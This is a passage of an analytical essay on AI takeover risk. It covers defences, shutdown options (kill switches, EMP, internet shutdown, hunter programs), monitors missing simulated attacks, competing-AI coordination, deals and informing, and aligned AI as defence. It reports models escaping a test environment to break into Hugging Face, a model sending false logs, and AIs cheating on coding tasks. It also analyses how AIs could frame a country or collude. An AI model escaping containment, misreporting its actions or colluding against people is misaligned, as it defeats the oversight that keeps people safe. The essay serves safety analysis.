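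In one example, Alice and Bob send each other messages that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan gets more capable, they add protections, such as keeping their keys offline and shielding their equipment so that no radio signals leak out. Their last resort is a one-time pad. Alice turns her message into numbers and adds a random number to each, using a list that only she and Bob have and never reuse. If AIvan intercepts the result, it learns only the message's length, because every possible message of that length could have produced the same result with some list of random numbers. An intercepted four-letter message could equally well be STOP or FIRE, and AIvan couldn't work out which, however intelligent it was.

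AIvan would do better to steal the list or trick someone who has it. The RAND researchers suggest requiring several people to approve any important action. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of five people, and their decisions were independent, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of persuading them all. But if any fake emergency that fooled one of them would fool all five, the chance would still be 10%. The defence therefore depends on the five having different sources of information.

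People have already beaten simpler versions of some of these protections. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges whose control computers had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. Defenders would also have to protect far more than messages, since an AI might threaten water, food, vehicles or power stations. It might need to damage only some of these to frighten people into giving up the rest.

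Unlike AIvan, a scheming AI may already have been given access by the people it targets. If Alice uses it to write her messages, it doesn't need to break the code to read them. Nor would an AI need to break into a hospital whose software it writes or a bank whose security flaws it repairs. The mathematics could still protect systems that no AI helps to run, but the more people depend on AI, the more they give up by keeping it out. These safeguards would therefore probably help most against an early takeover attempt.

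The defences would also have to be ready in time. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* concludes that people have to develop the tools they would need in a crisis long before it begins. It is hard to prepare for a danger that many people doubt, but some of the defences would be useful even if no AI attempted a takeover. Cleaner air would reduce flu and colds, and secure software would keep out human thieves.

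## Could governments shut down an AI that had spread?

If an AI runs at one known site and the site's owner wants to stop it, the owner can probably do so by cutting its network connection, stopping the software or switching off the power. President Trump has said that people will "always have something to stop them", as Scribner (2026) reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, but none of these methods works on copies running on computers that nobody has identified.

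Many cases fall between these two. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report, examines them and lists six responses, from the most precise to the bluntest.

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
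| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's hardware |
| Shut down the site | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach them |
| Force others to disconnect the site | Network companies | They miss one connection |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or government | The site has backup power, or the AI has hardware abroad |

In the report's main example, a firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it on rented hardware. Over several weeks, the model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the hardware. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the site's power quickly. Officials would probably need a court order, and backup power might keep the site running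 anyway, as it did at data centres in two recent grid disconnections.

The legal obstacles matter more in the weeks when people are still arguing about whether there is an emergency, and a patient AI could use those weeks to spread. Once the emergency is obvious, officials might ignore the obstacles.

The six responses also wouldn't fail independently. An AI that sent its developer false logs or deceived the people who could order a shutdown might defeat several at once.

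### Finding copies faster than they spread

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI has since changed its procedures so that an AI monitor reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But Scribner also describes an Anthropic test in which monitors had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. They missed half of the attacks all ten times and reliably caught only eight. Anthropic designed these attacks for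 the test, so the results may not apply to ordinary misbehaviour, but a scheming AI would also choose its attacks carefully.

Once copies have escaped, people have to remove them faster than they spread. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, and each makes an average of 0.2 new ones a day. If people then delete 30% of all copies each day, the number falls by 16% a day and reaches zero in about eight weeks. If they delete only 15%, the number grows by 2% a day. The last copies would probably be the hardest to find, so even the first case is optimistic.

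A frontier model needs AI chips, which limits where it can hide. But it could still use many sites, since even a small data centre could run many copies. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI can set itself up elsewhere before people find it and order a shutdown.

### Three last resorts

A RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), assumes that containment has failed and that an AI threatening catastrophe has spread around the world or soon will. It considers three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

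A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground produces an **electromagnetic pulse** that can damage electronics below. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. But each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, and how much time is unknown.

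Nobody knows how much damage the pulse would do to an AI. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. The pulse might do less harm to the AI than to the power grid and communications that people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

Vermeer thinks that if people knew where the AI was, they would do better to cut the power there than to use a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. If they didn't know, the pulse might require hundreds of warheads. It is therefore hard to think of a situation in which the pulse would be the best choice.

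**Shutting down the internet.** This could stop an AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its copies. There are three main ways to attempt it:

- The largest network companies could all withdraw the routes they advertise to other networks, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. Many of these companies are outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
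- The 12 organisations that run the internet's root name servers could switch them off. These servers help to turn names like those of websites into numerical addresses. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries, so this is probably the easiest option. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
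- People could physically disconnect the network. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer thinks it would be impossible in any useful time.

Any of these would disrupt payments, emergency services and industrial control systems. None would remove the AI from machines it was already running on, but stopping its spread could still help. In the example above, if the copies could not replicate, deleting 15% a day would remove them all in about eight weeks. But people would have to find the copies without using the internet.

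Vermeer describes two kinds of program that could be sent after a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine, using up the computing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The hunter's big advantage is that its owners could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal whatever computing power it could. But a hunter independent enough to win might also be hard to control. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other two options and would do less damage, but they are still highly speculative. People would have to develop them before a crisis to have any hope of using them quickly.

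Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has spread worldwide. This is good evidence about a late stage of a takeover attempt, but little evidence about how often an attempt would get that far. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and any plan that would need long negotiations with other countries. Vermeer thinks planning with other countries in advance could provide better options.

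### A rehearsal in Washington

RAND has also tested how officials might react. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Fifty participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of whom had held top posts, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

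In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, but they don't communicate and nobody knows their goals.

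The players' choices depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. Since they could hardly do both, they looked for steps that made sense in either case. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

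A scheming AI might not need to hide an attack if it could make the attack look like China's, because its two strongest opponents would then prepare to fight each other.

Real investigators have had similar trouble. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model it ran on. It found out days later, when OpenAI came forward. A developer couldn't come forward if it didn't know what its model had done.

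In the second turn, players wanted to counterattack but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for several things that would have to exist before a crisis:

- a way to analyse unfamiliar AI systems quickly
- communications that the AI couldn't compromise
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- agreements with companies on how to shut down particular machines
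- a private channel to the Chinese government

They disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

Many players thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible by then, partly because RAND had decided in advance that the AI would spread, and the players had only two hours and no prepared plans. The disagreement over whom to blame is more informative, because it arose before anyone told them that an AI was involved.

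### Would people learn from earlier failures?

Governments might never have to shut down an AI that had spread if smaller incidents led them to act first. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith expects that a frightening failure could lead to recalls, new laws or treaties, and perhaps worldwide bans that would seem impossible today. He cites the retreat from nuclear power after accidents, and points out that people have largely avoided human cloning and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950.

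His contrasting example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. Many countries and companies contribute to it, and each has reasons to leave the sacrifices to others.

Carlsmith acknowledges that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace than harm from emissions, which should make people quicker to respond. The nuclear comparison also has a weakness, because a power-seeking AI, unlike radioactive contamination, would work against anyone trying to correct it.

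He gives three main reasons why correction might fail. First, AI might improve too quickly, especially if AI systems do most of the research. A lead of a few months could then become a large advantage in capability.

Second, people might fix only the failures they can see. If developers punish a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. If warning signs then became rarer, people might conclude that the early problems arose because the models weren't intelligent enough. Carlsmith thinks there may be no period of obvious power-seeking, because an AI clever enough to see the benefits of power may also see that people would catch it.

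Third, safety may require large sacrifices. This would put careful companies at a disadvantage, and it could weaken the defenders if they use safe but less capable AI against a rogue system. Carlsmith thinks all the cautious developers might at some point know that certain systems are dangerous while others keep using them.

The events of July 2026 were an early test of whether people would respond to a warning. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations during tests. Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and a firm using a Chinese model also reported possible rogue behaviour, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A contractor that worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta may have accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet, so the incidents are weak evidence of scheming.

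### What was ready by late 2026

US Representatives Lieu and Moran responded that month by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to be able to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut a model down completely. It would also let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown. According to Tom's Hardware, companies would have 15 days to report serious incidents, such as unintended conduct that killed ten people or did $100 million of damage, and could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

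That damage threshold is one ten-thousandth of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, so the law could apply long before a crisis on that scale. But as DW notes, it would still rely on companies to cooperate. Even a cooperative developer can't switch off copies on hardware it doesn't control. A 15-day deadline is also very long when an AI can take thousands of actions in a weekend.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that three proposals from California and Congress that included emergency shutdowns were under discussion in late November, but none had become law. Colgan and colleagues think such proposals focus on who should order a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. TechRound reports that 11 MPs backed the idea, but it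 initially lacked the government's endorsement.

California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents. The Future Society, which works on AI policy, points out that reporting an incident isn't the same as responding to it, and that the United States has no federal plan for an AI that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese guidelines also set out severity levels and a four-stage response, according to The Strategist. China is therefore ahead on paper, but a plan for AI incidents in general may not work against an AI that is trying to defeat it.

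In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence. This would help with copies that a developer can't reach, because stolen copies would stop when the licence on their chips ran out, even if nobody knew where they were. Versions of this technology already exist, but they would have to withstand sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries would also have to agree to build it into all advanced chips, and copies could still run on older chips for years.

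### Stalemate

People might stop an AI from winning but be unable to get rid of it. Carlsmith suggests it might have so many backups that people would have to destroy every computer to remove them all. Or it might control weapons so powerful that neither side wanted to keep fighting. People might then compromise and share power with the AI, perhaps limiting it to certain places or activities.

He thinks the situation would already be dire by then and doubts it would last. An AI with long-term goals would still want more power and would have years to look for another opportunity. Those years might also help people, who could replace their computers, develop better tools for finding copies, or build AI systems they could trust.

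A stalemate isn't a takeover while people still have a realistic chance of regaining control, but it could become one, so a forecaster has to estimate how it would end. Suppose that in each year of a stalemate the AI has a 3% chance of completing its takeover and people have a 1% chance of removing it. If those odds never changed, three-quarters of stalemates would eventually end in takeover. Counting every stalemate as a failed attempt would therefore underestimate the AI's chances. If 20 of 100 attempts ended in outright takeover and another 20 in a stalemate like this one, the AI's eventual success rate would be 35%, not 20%.

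## Do many competing AI systems make takeover less likely?

An AI that tried to take over might have to defeat other AI systems as well as governments. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin described what he calls "polytheistic AI", in which every country, and perhaps every company and person, has its own AI. In this world, no single AI could take over, because many others would be about as powerful. Buterin thought this would be better than one central AI under any normal political theory, but he worried that it would be unstable, because one AI could easily get ahead of the rest.

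Even a stable balance of power among AI systems might not protect people. If none of the systems were trustworthy, they might work together against humanity, or compete until people no longer had any say.

### Could one system get far ahead?

"Takeoff" is the period when AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast or "hard" takeoff might last days or months, and a slow or "soft" one might last years. Takeoff can also be concentrated in one project or spread across many. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the classic picture of a fast, concentrated takeoff, in which a single project builds an AI that rapidly improves itself and gains a decisive strategic advantage before anyone can catch up.

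Buterin's worry about stability depends on how AI systems grow. If they all grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of their power stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead gets bigger in relative terms. The table compares two AI systems, one starting with 20% more power than the other. In the middle column, both double in power every year. In the last column, each AI's growth rate rises in proportion to its power, starting at 24% a year for the leader and 20% for the follower.

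| Year | Leader's power relative to the follower's, equal exponential growth | Leader's power relative to the follower's, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

The accelerating case can't last, because the formula gives the leader infinite power two months after year 4. But it shows why measuring a lead in months can be misleading. The follower stays about three months behind throughout the middle column. In the last column it stays about ten months behind, even though the leader goes from slightly stronger to six times as strong.

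Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that increases computing power 100-fold. Whoever made the discovery could immediately use it to find all the other possible improvements before anyone else.

### Why a decisive lead might be hard to get

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive strategic advantage is less likely than many people suppose. They are writing about countries that hope to dominate their rivals by being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of thinking. If we number the levels of AI capability, people who want to race seem to assume that at some level, an AI can defeat anyone whose AI is one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader might instead need to reach level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15.

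They give several reasons why such a large lead would be hard to get. Catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, partly because followers can train their models on the leader's outputs. Military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of weapons like drones, which take time to build. A powerful state could also steal the leading model. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would reliably keep out such a state. If theft failed, a state that feared defeat might sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them.

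Some of this is less reassuring when the danger is a scheming AI rather than a foreign government. If one country stole a scheming model from another, the theft would restore the balance between them, but both would then be running the schemer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if AI improved itself very quickly, people might lose control of it, and then no country would hold the advantage. That is a good reason for countries not to race, but it doesn't reassure anyone worried about AI takeover. The need to build weapons and the threat of missiles would still hold back an AI.

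Experts on international relations also disagree. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that a superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence used them.

The lead an AI needs also depends on how fast technology is advancing. Kokotajlo argued that a lead of about 30 years was probably enough to dominate others during the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, he reasoned, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. He later realized he had overlooked that faster progress also shortens leads, because rivals need less time to discover what the leader already knows. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from ideas that everyone can use, its lead in time will shrink quickly.

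He still thought a single company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the important research. It wouldn't have to defeat the US government in a war, because its AI might gain control of the government through lobbying and activism.

An AI might not need a large general lead. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) argues that an AI could win with one method of attack that existing defences couldn't stop, if it could also rebuild afterwards. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge in that one area might be enough. In Sotala's example, an AI releases deadly plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to take over what people leave behind.

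How large an advantage an AI needs to take over depends on its aims. An AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi might accept any amount of destruction, but one that wanted the people now alive to be happy would need a less destructive and probably harder plan.

Having many AI systems might not prevent a plague attack like the one in Sotala's example, because it wouldn't harm the other AI systems directly. They would have a reason to stop it if they still depended on human workers.

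### How close were developers in late 2026?

No AI company had a large public lead in late 2026. In October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, and Google was the closest it had been to them since February, according to Stewart. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, eight more than Google's model had scored in October.

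Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open ones. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days. The gap doesn't seem to be changing much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average gaps of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

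The gap in cybersecurity is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A model six months behind can still be dangerous. In an Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

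These gaps may matter more than they used to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. At that rate, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

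METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Such feedback could make growth faster than exponential, but it doesn't show that the leader is pulling away, because rivals may be getting similar help. The size of the speed-up is also very uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

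Public comparisons also leave out companies' private models, so nobody outside the companies can tell how large the real gap between them is. Suppose the leader's best private model is four months ahead of its best public one, and a rival's best public model is three months behind the leader's. If the rival has no better private model, it is seven months behind. If it also has a private model four months ahead of its public one, the gap is still three months.

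A system can also have a large advantage in one skill without a much higher overall score, and Sotala's argument is about that kind of advantage. Overall scores also don't measure the chips, money and access to weapons that an AI could use in a takeover attempt. The public evidence therefore gives good reason to think that several systems had similar general abilities in late 2026, but only weak reason to think that none of them will get a decisive lead.

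### Would rivals keep each other in check?

Suppose several scheming AI systems are about equally capable and want different things. Each would have a reason to stop the others, because a world run by a rival might be no better for it than one run by people. If one discovered that another was planning a takeover, it could point people to evidence that they could check without having to trust either AI.

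Aschenbrenner had roughly this protection in mind when he compared a misaligned AI to China, kept in check by its competitors. It should work best when each AI has something to lose. An AI that people were about to replace might gamble on a rival's plan.

Rivals don't always unite against the strongest of them. Napoleon's enemies needed six coalitions to force him from power in 1814, partly because he kept making separate peace deals with them.

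Carlsmith's answer was that people could lose out anyway, just as competition between human groups has never given chimpanzees control over their future.

The comparison is a good argument that a balance of power among AI systems isn't enough by itself to protect people. But people, unlike chimpanzees, could warn one AI system about another's plans or reward it for changing sides, as long as the systems still needed something from them.

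### How AI systems might make a deal

The bad ending of *AI 2027* describes how two rival AI systems could make a deal. The leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned and have different aims. The Chinese AI is too weak to win by itself, but it can threaten to reveal the plot to humans. Carrying out the threat would get both systems shut down, so it isn't entirely believable, but it is enough to get the Chinese AI a promise of a few per cent of the resources of space.

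In public, the two AI systems negotiate a peace treaty between their countries. Both governments agree to replace their existing AI with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, and to install chips that can't run anything else. Consensus-1 serves the two misaligned systems, though people think it will keep the peace for both countries.

Two AIs that build a system together to carry out their bargain don't have to rely on each other's promises. This solves the problem of trust that Goldstein thought might lead to war between people and AI. People even help enforce the bargain by inspecting the chips. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might let countries make binding commitments to each other, and AI systems could make commitments to one another in the same way.

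However, people could make the Chinese AI a better offer. If the deal gives it 3% of the future and the plan has a 90% chance of success, its expected share is 2.7%. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity would prefer a believable offer of slightly more than that. In the scenario, people make no such offer because they think both AI systems are loyal.

### How people could lose without any AI winning

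AI systems might not need a deal to take over. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a "gradual" takeover in which every AI does what its users want, but competition pushes people to rely on AI more and more. A company that lets AI make its decisions outperforms one that waits for human managers, and a country that automates its army can threaten one that doesn't. Eventually, people no longer control the institutions that govern them.

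Suppose people directly control 95% of the world's wealth and AI systems control the other 5%. If people's wealth doubles every ten years and the AI systems' wealth doubles every two, the AI systems would have half of all wealth after about 11 years and 93% after 20, even if they never cooperated and none ever got far ahead of the others.

People might still be able to take that wealth back by changing the law, so this wouldn't necessarily be a takeover. It would be part of a takeover attempt only if some of the AI systems were scheming to gain control. Competition would help the schemers, because anyone who stopped using AI would fall behind rivals who kept using it.

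### When would AI systems join together?

An open attempt to seize control would need much more coordination than a gradual one. Karnofsky thinks the AI systems' main obstacle would be coordinating with each other.

Suppose there are ten misaligned AI systems from different developers. A takeover succeeds if at least six join, and those that joined share control. If fewer join, people shut down those that did. Each AI therefore joins only if it expects at least five others to join.

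If each of the ten AIs expects none of the others to join a takeover, it stays out, because it would be shut down if it acted alone. If each expects the other nine to join, it joins too, because the takeover will succeed whatever it does and joining gets it a share. Both outcomes are stable, so the same ten systems, with the same aims and abilities, could leave people in charge for decades or overthrow them tomorrow, depending on what they expect of each other.

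In practice, each AI would be unsure whether the others would join a takeover attempt. It needs at least five of the other nine to join, and the table shows how likely that is if they decide independently.

| Chance that each other AI joins | Chance that at least five of the nine join |
|---|---|
| 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 90% |

A modest change in expectations can therefore make a hopeless plan look almost certain to work. The change could also be sudden. If people publicly failed to shut down a rogue AI, for instance, every other AI would see the failure and know that the rest had seen it too. They could all become more willing to join a takeover, even without communicating.

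Competing AI systems might not decide independently whether to join a takeover attempt. Developers often use similar data and training methods, so their models may reason alike. An AI inclined to join would then have some reason to think that others were too, which would make it more likely that all or none of them would join than that only some would.

The need for **secrecy** makes it harder for AIs to join forces. Without a public signal, an AI that wanted five partners would have to reveal its aims to each of them. If each had an independent 10% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that none did would be 59%. If encouraging informers raised each one's chance of reporting to 40%, the plot would stay secret only 8% of the time. Hidden messages would help the AI avoid human eavesdroppers but wouldn't protect it from an informer.

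**Betrayal** has a less obvious effect. Suppose all ten systems are expected to join, they have agreed to share the future equally, and the plan has a 90% chance of success. Each AI values its present position as much as 5% of the future. The table compares its options.

| The AI's choice | If it trusts the others | If it expects a 50% chance of being cheated out of its share |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 9% | 4.5% |
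| Stay out and keep quiet | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Inform, stop the plot and keep its position | 5% | 5% |

If the AI fears betrayal, it would prefer that nobody attempted a takeover, but it is still better off joining than staying out, because the others will probably win without it. Distrust can therefore prevent the takeover attempt only if an AI can inform on the others and keep its position afterwards. If people would shut down the informer too, as *AI 2027* assumes, the AI gains nothing by informing and is better off joining.

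This suggests that people should promise in advance to spare an AI that reports a plot. If the AI systems trust each other, people would also have to reward an informer enough that informing is worth more to it than 9% of the future. Either way, the informer needs someone to tell, and in a late attempt the plotters might already run the police, the newspapers and the company's security team.

Researchers could test whether such offers work by giving agents from different developers conflicting aims and a secret plan that fails unless most of them join, and offering them a reward for reporting it.

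### When more systems would make people safer

Suppose an AI with no serious rivals has a 60% chance of taking over. In a world with ten comparable systems, an AI that tries alone has only a 10% chance, but a group of six or more has a 90% chance. If there is a 30% chance that such a group forms, and otherwise one AI tries alone, the overall chance of success is 34% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). Having ten systems therefore makes people much safer. But if such a group is more than 62.5% likely to form, people would be safer with the single AI.

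Competition between AI systems probably protects better against early takeover attempts than later ones. Systems at roughly human level would have to find partners while people were watching, and they might have few ways to make sure the others kept a deal. Later systems may understand each other better, run more of the world's communications and have less to fear from informers. Competition could therefore protect people for years and then fail after they had come to rely on it.

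## Would aligned AI systems tip the balance?

Misaligned rivals might hold a scheming AI back for their own reasons, but AI systems people could trust would be better allies. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, wanted it to pay more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI. Defenders with aligned AI could be many times stronger than the unaided people in many takeover stories.

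An AI wouldn't need perfect values to help against a takeover. It would only have to do the defensive work people give it and refuse to join the attacker. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that existing AI systems were clearly misaligned, since they cheated on coding tasks and did other things nobody wanted, but he saw few signs of them seeking power. He said that many people also have ugly desires and still do useful, peaceful work.

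### What trustworthy AI could do

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* lists many jobs that aligned AI systems could do. They could repair software and perhaps prove that important code is secure, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself or steal computing power. They could look for signs of rogue activity, warn people about manipulation and help design vaccines. Even ordinary commercial work might help a little, because a rogue AI would find it harder to get rich if aligned ones had already taken the easy profits.

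AI could also advise governments. It is well suited to forecasting because people can check its predictions against events and train it to do better. A government with good forecasts might see the danger in a new model before anyone deployed it. AI negotiators might find agreements that rival countries had missed, and design ways for each country to check that the other was complying.

Carlsmith thinks the most important job for aligned AI systems is safety research. AI systems are already speeding up the development of more capable AI, and safety research would fall further behind each year if it still depended on human scientists. AI systems could do this research much faster, for instance by running huge numbers of small analyses to understand how a larger model works.

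Repairs and warnings could lower the chance that an attempt succeeds this year. Research would mostly help later, by giving people stronger AI that they could safely use.

### The case for optimism

Karnofsky's essay *Success without dignity* describes how people might handle AI badly and still avoid a takeover. In the first of two phases, AI is roughly as capable as people, and fairly simple safety measures are enough to get useful work out of it. In the second, people use that work to prepare for superintelligence.

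Even a short first phase could produce a lot. Ten million copies working at human speed for three months would do 2.5 million years of work. Karnofsky thinks this might produce a cheap way to align much more capable systems, or a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act. AI might also become so good at repairing software that defenders could contain even very capable attackers. One such breakthrough could be enough, so safety research wouldn't have to keep pace with AI development forever.

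Karnofsky imagines the three leading companies taking moderate precautions, weaker companies taking fewer, and some taking none. Aligned systems would then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and could use their numbers to keep misaligned systems in the minority. The leaders' AI systems would run most of the economy while looking for rogue systems and disrupting their plans. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the good side would probably win if it had 70%, 90% or 99% of the resources. He compared it to the police, who mostly keep order even though they have to follow rules that criminals ignore.

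History gives this some support. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft found that the stronger side won about 71% of wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998. Many of the weaker sides that won only had to hold out until a foreign army went home, whereas a scheming AI would have to take control of everyone else. The police comparison is less convincing, because most criminals want to live off society rather than overthrow it, and they rarely all act together.

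Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, worried that attack might be much easier than defence, especially with biological weapons. He also thought a reckless company might overtake the careful ones, or that countries might rush AI into their armed forces to keep up with each other. Karnofsky accepted that any of this could happen but didn't see why people should expect it.

His essay considers three objections: AI might become far more capable than people before people can use human-level systems, even human-level AI might need dangerous ambitions to work well, and a few attackers might be able to defeat many defenders. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. But if each had a 40% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 78%.

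The first two objections are mainly about whether people would have aligned AI to help them, and only the third is directly about whether a takeover attempt would succeed.

### Why the help might fall short

Safety measures can make an AI less useful by taking up computing power, slowing it down or stopping it from doing certain tasks. People in the field call this loss the safety tax or alignment tax. In his exchange with Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith worried that the tax might be too high for aligned systems to compete, or that reliable alignment methods might work only on weaker models.

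Karnofsky thinks developers can get large safety benefits for a very small tax, and he joined Anthropic partly to work on such measures. But he gave no measurement of the tax, and he has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife cofounded it. Some evidence suggests that safety and capability can improve together. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) reports that the company's new model was better at finding software flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment. But this doesn't show how capable the model would have been if Anthropic had ignored safety.

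An aligned AI would also have to follow rules that its opponent could ignore. For example, it might refuse to break into a stranger's computer to delete a rogue copy, while the copy could break in wherever it liked. People could loosen the rules, but that is risky too. Carlsmith pointed out that anyone who wants their AI to win a fight has a reason to give it more freedom and resources.

Aschenbrenner hoped that many specialised systems, such as AI built only for cyber defence, would give people enough strength without this danger. Carlsmith doubted it because he expected AI that could plan and understand its situation to be better at science, strategy and persuasion. He called a defence without aligned systems of that kind "a temporary fix if it works at all". It could still be valuable if people used the time to build something better. The specialised hunter programs in RAND's study of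 last resorts would be one example of such a fix.

Aligned systems might also arrive too late. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to greatly improve people's defences but can't yet disempower humanity. He isn't sure it exists or that it would last long. Better defences would extend it by making takeover harder, and he thinks this period would be an especially useful time to slow AI development. If AI passed through the sweet spot in six months, it might do years' worth of research, but people would have little time to apply the results in hospitals, power stations and armies.

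Too few aligned systems might be working on defence. A company with ten million copies of its AI could use nearly all of them to improve its products and leave a few thousand to work on safety.

### How much difference reliable help would make

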